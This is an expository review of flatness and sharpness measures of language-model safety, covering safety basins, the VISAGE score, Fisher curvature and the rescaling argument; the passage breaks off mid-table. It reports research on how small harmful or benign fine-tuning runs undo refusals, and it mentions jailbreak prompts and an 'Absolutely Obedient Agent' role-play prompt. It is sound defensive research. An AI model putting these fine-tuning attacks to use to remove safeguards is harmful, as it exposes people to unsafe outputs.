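# Whether flatness measures of AI model safety mean anything: reparameterization and its alternatives

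## Flatness, sharpness and what safety robustness can mean

Flatness measures of AI safety are scores for how much a language model's safe behaviour changes when someone alters its weights slightly. Researchers say a model is in a flat, or wide, safe region if it keeps refusing harmful requests after many small alterations, and in a sharp, or narrow, one if a tiny alteration is enough to make it comply. Some researchers take a wide region as a sign that the model's safety training will last when other people train the model further. A well-known problem is that the weights of many neural networks can be rewritten so that standard flatness scores change enormously while the outputs stay exactly the same. It isn't obvious what anyone could learn about safety from a score with that property.

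### Weights, loss and safety training

A neural network computes a function determined by the numbers it learns, called weights or parameters. One full setting of the weights, written $\theta$, is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, or about eight billion dimensions for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. A language model's function takes a prompt $x$ and assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Different points can give the same function, and we can't distinguish such points by examining only prompts and responses.

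Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta)$, which measures how badly the outputs fit a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly shifts the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Developers mostly care about generalization, which is success on examples the network has never seen. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines the generalization error as the gap between the loss on the training examples and the expected loss on new ones.

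A language model fresh from its first training on web text has no particular tendency to turn down harmful requests. Developers add one by safety training: they train the model on examples of good responses, refusals among them, and on human judgements of which responses are better. The usual yardstick for the result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts,

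$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{a judge rates the response to }x\text{ unsafe}\big].$$

The choice of judge can affect the results. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used another language model as the judge. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) searched the responses for stock refusal phrases, which is faster but cruder. In that study, a Llama 2 model without safety training sometimes just repeated the developer's standing instructions when given the chat format of its safety-trained version, and the search counted this as a refusal.

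Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. Starting from $\theta$, it looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the responses $y_i$ in the dataset more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\sum_i -\log \pi_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Harmful fine-tuning uses a dataset that contains harmful requests with compliant answers, while benign fine-tuning uses ordinary material such as Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that both kinds damage refusals, and Guo and colleagues have since found much larger damage from benign data.

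| Experiment | Model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one pass | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | 0% | 85.7% |

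The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and the one on Llama 2 took five gradient steps. The rows aren't strictly comparable. Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the worst harmfulness score on a five-point scale. For Llama 2 on Alpaca, they also followed Meta's recommended settings, whereas Guo and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each step) two and a half times as large. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally damaged safety more, so some of the gap between 16% and 86% probably comes from the training settings.

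### Four measures of flatness

Most of the formulas in this area come from the study of ordinary training losses. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) sets out the common ones. Let $\theta$ be a minimum of the loss, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

- Volume: take the largest connected region around $\theta$ in which the loss stays below $L(\theta)+\epsilon$. Its volume is the flatness.
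- Worst loss in a ball: allow any change $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$ and find the one that hurts most,
$$\frac{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)}{1+L(\theta)}.$$
- Largest Hessian eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$: the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction.
- Hessian trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)=\sum_i\lambda_i$: the sum of the curvatures over a full set of perpendicular directions.

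A large volume means a flat minimum. For the other measures a large value means a sharp one. (The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for a height of the loss in the volume measure and for a distance in the ball measure.)

These quantities are closely related. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for a small change the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

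The worst weight change of length $\epsilon$ points along the top eigenvector of the Hessian $H$ and raises the loss by $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}(H)$. A change of the same length in a random direction raises it on average by $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. In the same quadratic approximation, the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the product of all the eigenvalues grows, and a single zero eigenvalue makes it infinite.

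In high dimensions, worst-case measures (the ball and the top eigenvalue) and average-case measures (random perturbations and the trace) can give very different results at the same point. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the loss has curvature 1,000 in one direction and zero in all the others. A step of length 0.1 in the curved direction raises the loss by 5, while a random step of that length raises it by 0.000005 on average. An experimenter who tried a few hundred random directions would conclude that there was no sharp direction.

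*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) points out that the worst case is always an upper bound on the average case, and proves that, among equally good minima, penalising one favours different solutions from penalising the other. Conventions for the noise also differ. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines average-case sharpness with independent Gaussian noise on the weights. With noise of standard deviation $\rho$ on each weight, the expected rise is $\tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, without the division by $n$, because the noise vector gets longer as the network grows. A claim that bigger models are flatter is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses.

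### From generalization to safety

The idea that flatness is good is older than language models. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed an algorithm that searches for large connected regions of nearly constant error, and they developed it further in 1997. They reasoned that in a flat region one can round the weights coarsely with little effect on the error, so the network takes fewer bits to describe, and that a network with a short description length is less likely to have merely memorized its examples.

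Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived the idea for modern networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained small-batch and large-batch versions of six image and speech networks, computing each step from 256 examples or from a tenth of the training set, respectively. Both versions of one small image network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch version scored 77.3% on new images, compared with 80.0% for the small-batch version, and its worst-case sharpness was 707, compared with 29. Across the six networks, the large-batch versions were mostly one to two orders of magnitude sharper. They also noticed that the sharp minima were sharp only in a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the whole, and fairly flat in most other directions.

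The evidence linking flatness to generalization has since become much weaker. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the network's function. Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested networks, including transformers (the type behind language models), using sharpness measures that such rescaling does not affect. They found that sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on unfamiliar data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) likewise found that standard techniques against overfitting often led to both sharper minima and better generalization.

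Peng and colleagues applied the idea to safety by measuring ASR instead of loss. They moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and found that ASR stayed low for a while, then rose sharply, almost like a step. They named the low region the safety basin. In the older work, flatness was indirect evidence about new inputs, and later experiments have weakened the inference from weights to inputs. The safety work is largely about changes to the weights themselves, so a measurement that changes the weights is at least closer to what it is meant to assess.

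ASR also differs from a loss because each response counts as either safe or unsafe. With a fixed way of choosing responses, ASR stays constant under tiny changes to the weights and then jumps. Its Hessian is therefore zero or undefined, so only perturbation measures apply to it directly, and measuring curvature for a safety property requires a smooth stand-in. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the basin shape appears mainly when whole responses are scored as right or wrong, while scores based on probabilities gave a smooth surface. The paper interprets the basin as more than an effect of the threshold, since responses inside it often change their wording and are still correct.

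### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

The usual stand-in starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. For language models, $p$ and $q$ are two models' response probabilities for the same prompt, and the divergence is averaged over a set of prompts. It depends on the weights only through the models' outputs, so two settings of the weights that compute the same function have a KL divergence of zero.

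The Fisher information matrix describes the same thing for small changes of the weights:

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\right],$$

and to second order the KL divergence between the model before and after a change $\Delta\theta$ is $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$. It plays the part that the Hessian plays for a loss. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use it for safety by taking the prompts $x$ from a distribution that represents one safety skill, such as refusal. If the model matches the desired responses exactly, which they admit is an idealization, the drop in the average log-probability of those responses equals the KL divergence. A random step of length $\eta$ then costs on average $\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/2n$,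 the average-case formula again with $F$ in place of $H$.

Guo and colleagues compute a somewhat different matrix, using fixed refusals for $y$ instead of sampling responses from the model. Their matrix approximates KL divergence only to the extent that the model's own responses resemble those refusals.

### Three meanings of safety robustness

People mean different things when they call a model's safety robust, and much of the argument over flatness depends on which meaning they have in mind.

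- *Input robustness*: the model as it stands behaves safely on new prompts, including ones that attackers have written to get round its refusals. The quantity is $\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)$ on a wider or nastier set of prompts.
- *Damage robustness*: the model still behaves safely after random changes to its weights. The quantity is the average of $\mathrm{ASR}(\theta+\delta)$ over random $\delta$ of a stated size. VISAGE, the score that Peng and colleagues derive from the safety basin, is of this type.
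- *Training robustness*: the model still behaves safely after someone fine-tunes it. The quantity is $\mathrm{ASR}(A(\theta,D))$, where $A$ is a training procedure, with its learning rate and number of steps, and $D$ is a dataset.

Input robustness depends only on the function the model computes. If two points in weight space give the same outputs on every prompt, they refuse the same requests and are vulnerable to the same attacks, so a flatness score that differs between them can't be measuring input robustness. Damage robustness also depends on the functions computed at weights near $\theta$, and these can differ between two points that compute the same function.

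Training robustness depends on the route that training takes. For example, suppose a network has two weights and computes $f(x)=abx$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=10,\ b=0.1$ both give $f(x)=x$. One step of gradient descent on data that fit a steeper line changes $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$. A step size that raises the slope of the balanced network from 1 to 1.002 raises the slope of the unbalanced one from 1 to 1.100, a change about fifty times as large, even though both networks computed the same function before the step.

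Whether this happens depends on the training procedure. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) defines an update rule as invariant to a transformation of the weights if it leads to the same function whether or not one applies the transformation first. Plain gradient descent is not invariant to the rescaling in the toy case. *Path-SGD* (2015) presents an optimizer that is provably invariant to rescaling of individual units. Training robustness is therefore a property of a model and a training procedure together, and under most common procedures the model's function alone doesn't determine it.

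There is evidence for this in large models too. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between inference-time and training-time safety. Its method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges a few of the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its input, then inserts an extra layer that cancels the effect. The outputs stay the same, but the loss becomes so sharply curved that an optimizer has to take tiny steps, which slows fine-tuning. The extra layers change the architecture, so this isn't quite a comparison of two points in one weight space, and Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by making the model moderately larger. Still, the protection came from added sharpness. This doesn't contradict the idea of a safety basin, because the sharpness is in the attacker's training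 loss, whereas a safety basin is a flat region of the safety score. But any claim that "flat is durable" needs to specify which surface is flat.

Damage robustness and training robustness can also differ, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score of the language model Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. In the worst direction, safety collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights along a path that stayed safe for a shorter distance than random directions do. With ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics and coding scores held up.

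The results of Guo and colleagues support the same conclusion. Safety training lowered the top Fisher eigenvalues for refusal roughly a hundredfold in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so by that measure it made the model's safety much flatter. A hundred harmless examples still raised that model's attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 59.6%.

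## Measuring the safety of a model by perturbing its weights

A safety landscape is a plot of how a model's attack success rate (ASR) changes as its weights move away from their original values. Peng and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a low-compute way to measure how well a model's safety withstands damage to its weights, and to help developers predict how easily fine-tuning would break that safety. There is fairly good evidence that it measures robustness to damage, but little evidence that it predicts the effects of fine-tuning.

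### Drawing a safety landscape

The procedure for a single model has four steps.

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for every weight. Together the numbers form a direction $d$ in weight space.
2. Rescale the direction one layer at a time, so that the part belonging to layer $i$ is as long as that layer's weights $\theta_i$:
$$\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|.$$
3. Move the weights to $\theta+\alpha\hat d$, with $\alpha$ running from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps.
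4. At each stop, give the altered model the first 80 requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and count every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

At $\alpha=0.1$, every layer has moved by a tenth of its own norm, which helps keep differences in the overall size of models' weights from distorting comparisons. Adding a second random direction turns the curve into a surface. To compare two models, one can replace the random direction with the straight line between their weights.

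The four models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Vicuna's developers trained it from the raw Llama 2 weights, without Meta's safety training. All four had a safety basin, though its width and depth varied. The basin shape remained when Peng and colleagues replaced the keyword search with a safety classifier, and when they used a different set of harmful requests. They also measured safety along the line from raw Llama 2 to its chat version and found that it was flat around the chat version too. This surprised them, because one might expect a model that fine-tuning breaks so easily to sit on a sharp point.

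The outer parts of these plots are hard to interpret because the keyword search counts incoherent text, which contains no refusal phrases, as a successful attack. At $\alpha=-0.25$, one altered copy of Llama-2-7B-chat fluently began a tutorial on computer viruses, while the copy at $+0.25$ still refused. At both ends of the range, the output was incoherent.

Switching to another judge doesn't solve the problem, because judges can disagree more about a damaged model than about the original. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways. On the undamaged model, the three attack success rates ranged from 8% to 13%. Under the strongest noise, which was added to the model's internal signals instead of its weights, a search for refusal phrases gave 56%, one classifier gave 63% and another gave 23%.

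Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for safety. Peng and colleagues had believed that the basin shape was unique to safety, since scores on three knowledge tests changed gradually under the same perturbations. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scoring method. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score didn't change up to a noise level of 0.001 per weight, and the mathematics and general-knowledge scores held steady up to 0.0015. So we can learn little about safety training in particular from a flat region.

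The landscape also depends on the prompts. Four of six published jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) worked on the original Llama-2-7B-chat, but slight random changes to the weights made several copies much safer against these prompts. Six prompts are very few, but Vicuna showed the same sensitivity. An attack tuned to one exact setting of the weights can apparently fail on a nearby one.

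### The VISAGE score

VISAGE condenses the landscape into one number. With $S$ for the ASR at a perturbed point and $S_{\max}=100$, the definition for two random directions is

$$\mathrm{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-a,a),\;\beta\sim U(-b,b)}\big[S_{\max}-S(\alpha,\beta)\big]\quad\text{subject to } S<S_{\max},$$

with $a=b=0.5$. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. In practice Peng and colleagues used one direction at a time and averaged the scores of three, after checking on Llama-2-7B-chat that three gave nearly the same average as eight.

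Taken literally, the condition at the end removes every point where ASR has reached 100%. Two invented models show the effect.

| $\alpha$ | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of model A (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ASR of model B (%) | 100 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 100 |

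Model A has five points below 100%, with safety margins of 40, 95, 100, 95 and 60, so its score is $390/5=78$. Model B has nine such points and scores $770/9\approx 86$, only about a tenth higher, although its basin is far wider. If we average over all eleven points instead, A scores 35 and B scores 70. Under the literal definition, which averages only over points below 100%, a model that refused everything at its original weights and nothing at any other sampled point would score a perfect 100.

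The published numbers fit the literal definition better than the plain average. Llama-2-7B-chat stops producing fluent output beyond about $|\alpha|=0.4$. If ASR is near 100% over that outer fifth of the range, a plain average can't exceed 80, but the model's score is 85.32. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. VISAGE is therefore a poor guide to how far one can move the weights before safety fails, which is what people usually want from a flatness measure.

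The score also varies with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

| Model | No prompt | Own default prompt | Llama 2's prompt | Role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 81.10 | none exists | 90.40 | 78.40 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 |
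| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 |

The role-play prompt tells the model that it is now an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Llama 2's prompt, a request for safe and honest answers, scores better than no prompt in every row. Peng and colleagues conclude that this prompt improves safety universally, but it scores below the default prompts of Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3.

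The older Mistral model's VISAGE score rises from 21 to 86 without any change to its weights. The score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out.

### Does VISAGE predict fine-tuning risk?

Peng and colleagues argue that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning a model in advance, whatever the data. To test this, they fine-tuned all the weights of two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five epochs, then measured ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests.

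| Harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-chat (VISAGE 85.32) | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 (VISAGE 73.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score ended up slightly safer each time. But with only two models, a score unrelated to fine-tuning would order them correctly half the time. The plain ASR before fine-tuning also orders them correctly, and it doesn't require perturbing the weights.

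The differences are also small. After ten examples, both models had lost nearly all their safety. ASR on the smaller set of 80 requests was 90% for Llama 2 and 95% for Vicuna, a difference of four requests. After a hundred examples, it was 100% for both. The ranking would be almost useless to a developer deciding which model to release for fine-tuning.

Vicuna-7B-v1.5 also has two VISAGE scores, 73.26 in the fine-tuning comparison and 77.37 in the comparison of system prompts. Peng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The cause may be a different prompt, since the lower score is close to the 73.56 that Vicuna gets without a system prompt, or it may be a different draw of random directions. The difference of about 4 points is a third of the 12-point gap between the two models that supposedly predicts their behaviour.

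Another of their experiments counts against a score that works for any data. They fine-tuned the same two models on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, and ASR stayed close to zero. Each model started with the same VISAGE score as in the purely harmful run, but the outcomes were nearly as far apart as possible.

A later experiment conflicts with VISAGE's ranking of Llama 3 above Llama 2, which holds both with Llama 2's prompt and with none. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 1,000 examples from a news-sorting task, after replacing a tenth of the examples with harmful material. Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 73.6%. The comparison with VISAGE is imperfect because Yang and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights (a method called LoRA), used a different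 judge, and may have used a learning rate that suited one model better than the other. Still, the gap between the two models is 56 points, compared with 1 to 5 points in the comparison that supports VISAGE.

### Random and trained directions

There is a geometric reason to expect only a weak connection between a model's safety under random weight perturbations and its safety under fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had found that training paths lie in a subspace of very few dimensions, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any such subspace. For this reason, Peng and colleagues avoided random directions when they plotted the path that fine-tuning takes through weight space. They used the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one instead, and the plot showed that fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples moved Llama 2 out of its safety basin.

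The same geometry applies to VISAGE. In $n$ dimensions, the average size of the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is about 0.00001 for a model with seven billion weights. A random step of $\alpha=0.5$, the largest in a safety landscape, moves such a model along any particular harmful direction by only about 0.000005 of the length of its weight vector. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 tolerates a relative step of about 0.0099 in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. If the two scales are comparable, the largest random step moves the model only about 1/2000 of the distance in that direction at which it becomes unsafe.

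The noise level that Chen and colleagues use leads to the same conclusion for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. They say that a model has a $\sigma$-basin if its average score stays within a small tolerance of the original when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to its weights. For this model's safety they use $\sigma=0.003$, and noise of that size on every weight has a total length of about 251.

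| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| The developer's own further training for long inputs | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |

Harmful training of this kind makes the model's refusals collapse, yet the harmful run moved the weights only about 1/3,500 of the basin's radius. The developer's long-input training moved them two thousand times further, in a direction that behaved much like a random one. Peng and colleagues conclude that safety survives as long as fine-tuning stays inside the basin. These distances contradict that conclusion if the basin's edge is measured along random directions. If the edge is instead defined as the point where safety fails during fine-tuning, the conclusion is true by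 definition and can't be used to predict when safety will fail.

Random tests do have some logical connection to fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues adapt a theorem from work on adversarial inputs. Let $p_0$ be the average safety score of a model under noise of size $\sigma$. After any change to the weights of length $\ell$, however malicious, the average score under the same noise is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)-\frac{\ell}{\sigma}\right),$$

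where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. So average-case safety does limit worst-case damage. With $p_0=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.003$, though, the guaranteed score falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.004, and the harmful run went eighteen times as far. Covering that run would take noise eighteen times as strong, or about 0.055, and this model's coding score already drops to zero at 0.006. The guarantee also applies only to a model that receives fresh noise before use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

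When a model is trained on harmless data, the direction of training can change along the way. Springer and colleagues argue that the first updates on an unrelated task have almost no component in the small subspace where safety is sensitive, so the training at first looks as harmless as a random step. They then show that gradient descent doesn't keep the updates perpendicular to that subspace. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) hypothesizes that individual examples with unusually large gradients speed up a model's drift out of the safety basin. On either account, a test that samples straight lines from the starting point can miss the loss of safety.

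### The narrow safety basin

Yang and colleagues replaced random directions with meaningful ones. Their alignment direction is the difference between a model's weights after and before safety training,

$$d_{\text{aligned}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unaligned}},$$

which anyone can compute when a developer publishes both versions. Their harmful direction $d_{\text{harm}}$ is the change that fine-tuning on harmful data produces. They define the narrow safety basin as the set of pairs $(\alpha,\beta)$ for which

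$$S(\theta+\alpha\,\hat d_{\text{aligned}}+\beta\,\hat d_{\text{harm}})\le S_{\text{threshold}},\qquad |\alpha|\le\epsilon_1,\quad|\beta|\le\epsilon_2,\quad \epsilon_1\gg\epsilon_2.$$

The model can move much farther along the alignment direction than along the harmful one. They measured the longest tolerable step in each direction for three models. The last column gives the share of unsafe answers after ordinary fine-tuning on the contaminated news task.

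| Model | Longest step, alignment direction | Longest step, harmful direction | Unsafe answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 49.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 32.0% |

The tolerable steps differ by a factor of 13 in Llama 2, 44 in Qwen 2 and 67 in Gemma 2, which is good evidence that the basin's width varies greatly with direction. But even the width in the harmful direction doesn't predict the outcome of fine-tuning across these models. Qwen 2 tolerated the longest harmful step of the three, yet it was the least safe after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the same training recipe moves different models by different distances, so a width is of little use without an estimate of how far training will move the weights.

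Yang and colleagues show that the basin is narrow along harmful directions, but their data don't support their further claim that any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction quickly destroys safety. Almost every direction in a space of billions of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random ones along which a model's weights can move a long way safely. The paper reports an average cosine with the alignment direction of 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones, and treats the lower number as a sign that harmful training specifically avoids the alignment direction. But the formula for random directions predicts about 0.00001 over a whole seven-billion-weight model. The paper's random baseline is hundreds of times larger, perhaps because it was computed over smaller pieces of the model, so it's hard to conclude anything from the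 comparison.

Their training method, AsFT, adds a penalty to the ordinary task loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|C^{\perp}_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W\|^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change to the weights, $C^{\perp}_{\text{harm}}$ keeps only the part perpendicular to the alignment direction, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. The method works well in their tests. With Llama 2 and between 0% and 20% harmful data, it cut the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, and accuracy on the news task rose slightly, from 83.3% to 83.8%. Across four models on the standard mixture, the share fell from 43.1% to 7.6%.

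It's less clear that the alignment direction is responsible for AsFT's safety benefit. If $C^{\perp}_{\text{harm}}$ removes only one direction, the penalty applies to nearly all of the update, and AsFT may work mainly by keeping the model close to where it started. As a check, Yang and colleagues penalised only movement along the alignment direction and found no improvement in safety. Either explanation would lead us to expect this result, because so little of the update lies along that direction. Repeating the experiment with a random direction as the anchor would distinguish the two explanations.

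### Other perturbation scores from 2025 and 2026

The longest tolerable harmful step comes closest to measuring training robustness, but it moves the weights in a straight line, and finding the direction requires fine-tuning the model first. Most of the other recent scores are meant to measure damage robustness.

Liu and colleagues define a perturbation robustness gap,

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[f(\theta+\rho v)\big]-f(\theta),$$

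where $f$ is the loss from safety training and $\rho$ the size of the noise. Because $f$ is smooth, the gap registers small losses of safety that a count of refusals would miss. They also score each layer separately, adding the rise in loss when they disturb that layer at random to the rise when they quantize it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. They use the layer scores to decide where a model needs further safety training.

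Tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that random noise is an imperfect proxy even for other kinds of damage. The attack success rates (ASR) are based on detecting refusal phrases, and the accuracy figures are averages over 11 general tasks.

| Change to the model | ASR | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 67.8% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 16.3% | 64.9% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 21.7% | 62.3% |
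| Weight noise, level 2 | 28.3% | 59.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 22.8% | 65.3% |
| 4-bit weights and internal signals | 41.3% | 56.0% |

Storing the weights in 4 bits, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware, reduced safety about as much as the middle level of noise did but reduced general ability noticeably less. A developer who judged by random noise would underestimate how much safety a model can lose while still working well.

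In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) used VISAGE to compare ways of keeping Qwen 2.5 7B safe during fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 21.1, the existing defences Vaccine and SaLoRA scored 28.8 and 32.1, and their own method scored 56.1. They take the result as a sign of robustness to both noise and further adaptation, but it only supports robustness to noise, since they tested the models with random noise and not with a second round of fine-tuning. The score is also only loosely related to a model's safety before perturbation. The unperturbed Vaccine model answered 19.3% of harmful requests and the unperturbed SaLoRA model 3.4%, yet their VISAGE scores differ by only 3.3 points.

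Chen and colleagues offer a partial argument that a model that withstands small changes to its weights should also withstand small changes to its input. A small change to the model's first layer, which turns words into vectors, can have the same effect on the rest of the network as a small change to the input. They call this analysis heuristic, and it covers only replacing a word with one whose vector is very close, such as the same word with or without a leading space. Most jailbreaks change the prompt far more than that.

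## How rescaling weights changes sharpness but not behaviour

Rescaling a network's weights can change its flatness scores without changing its outputs. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues used this fact to argue that flatness, as usually defined, can't explain generalization. Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics, but researchers disagree about which comparisons of flatness remain valid in light of it.

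### Rescaling two layers

Dinh and colleagues studied networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: $\phi(z)=\max(z,0)$. If we multiply its input by a positive number $\alpha$, its output grows by the same factor, so $\phi(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\phi(z)$. Now take a network with one hidden layer, where $\theta_1$ stands for the weights going into the ReLUs and $\theta_2$ for the weights coming out. Multiply the first layer by $\alpha$ and divide the second by it:

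$$T_\alpha:(\theta_1,\theta_2)\mapsto(\alpha\,\theta_1,\;\alpha^{-1}\theta_2).$$

The hidden units now produce numbers $\alpha$ times as large, and the second layer divides them by $\alpha$, so the network's output is the same for every input. If the units also add constants (biases), we multiply those by $\alpha$ too. In deeper ReLU networks, we can rescale several layers at once, as long as the factors multiply to 1.

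The two-weight network from before, now written $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, is the smallest example. Suppose it should output 1 for the input 1, with loss

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2.$$

The loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2=1$, and at any such point the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $w_1^2w_2^2-1=0$, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, where the function doesn't change.

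| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Function computed | $f(x)=x$ | $f(x)=x$ |
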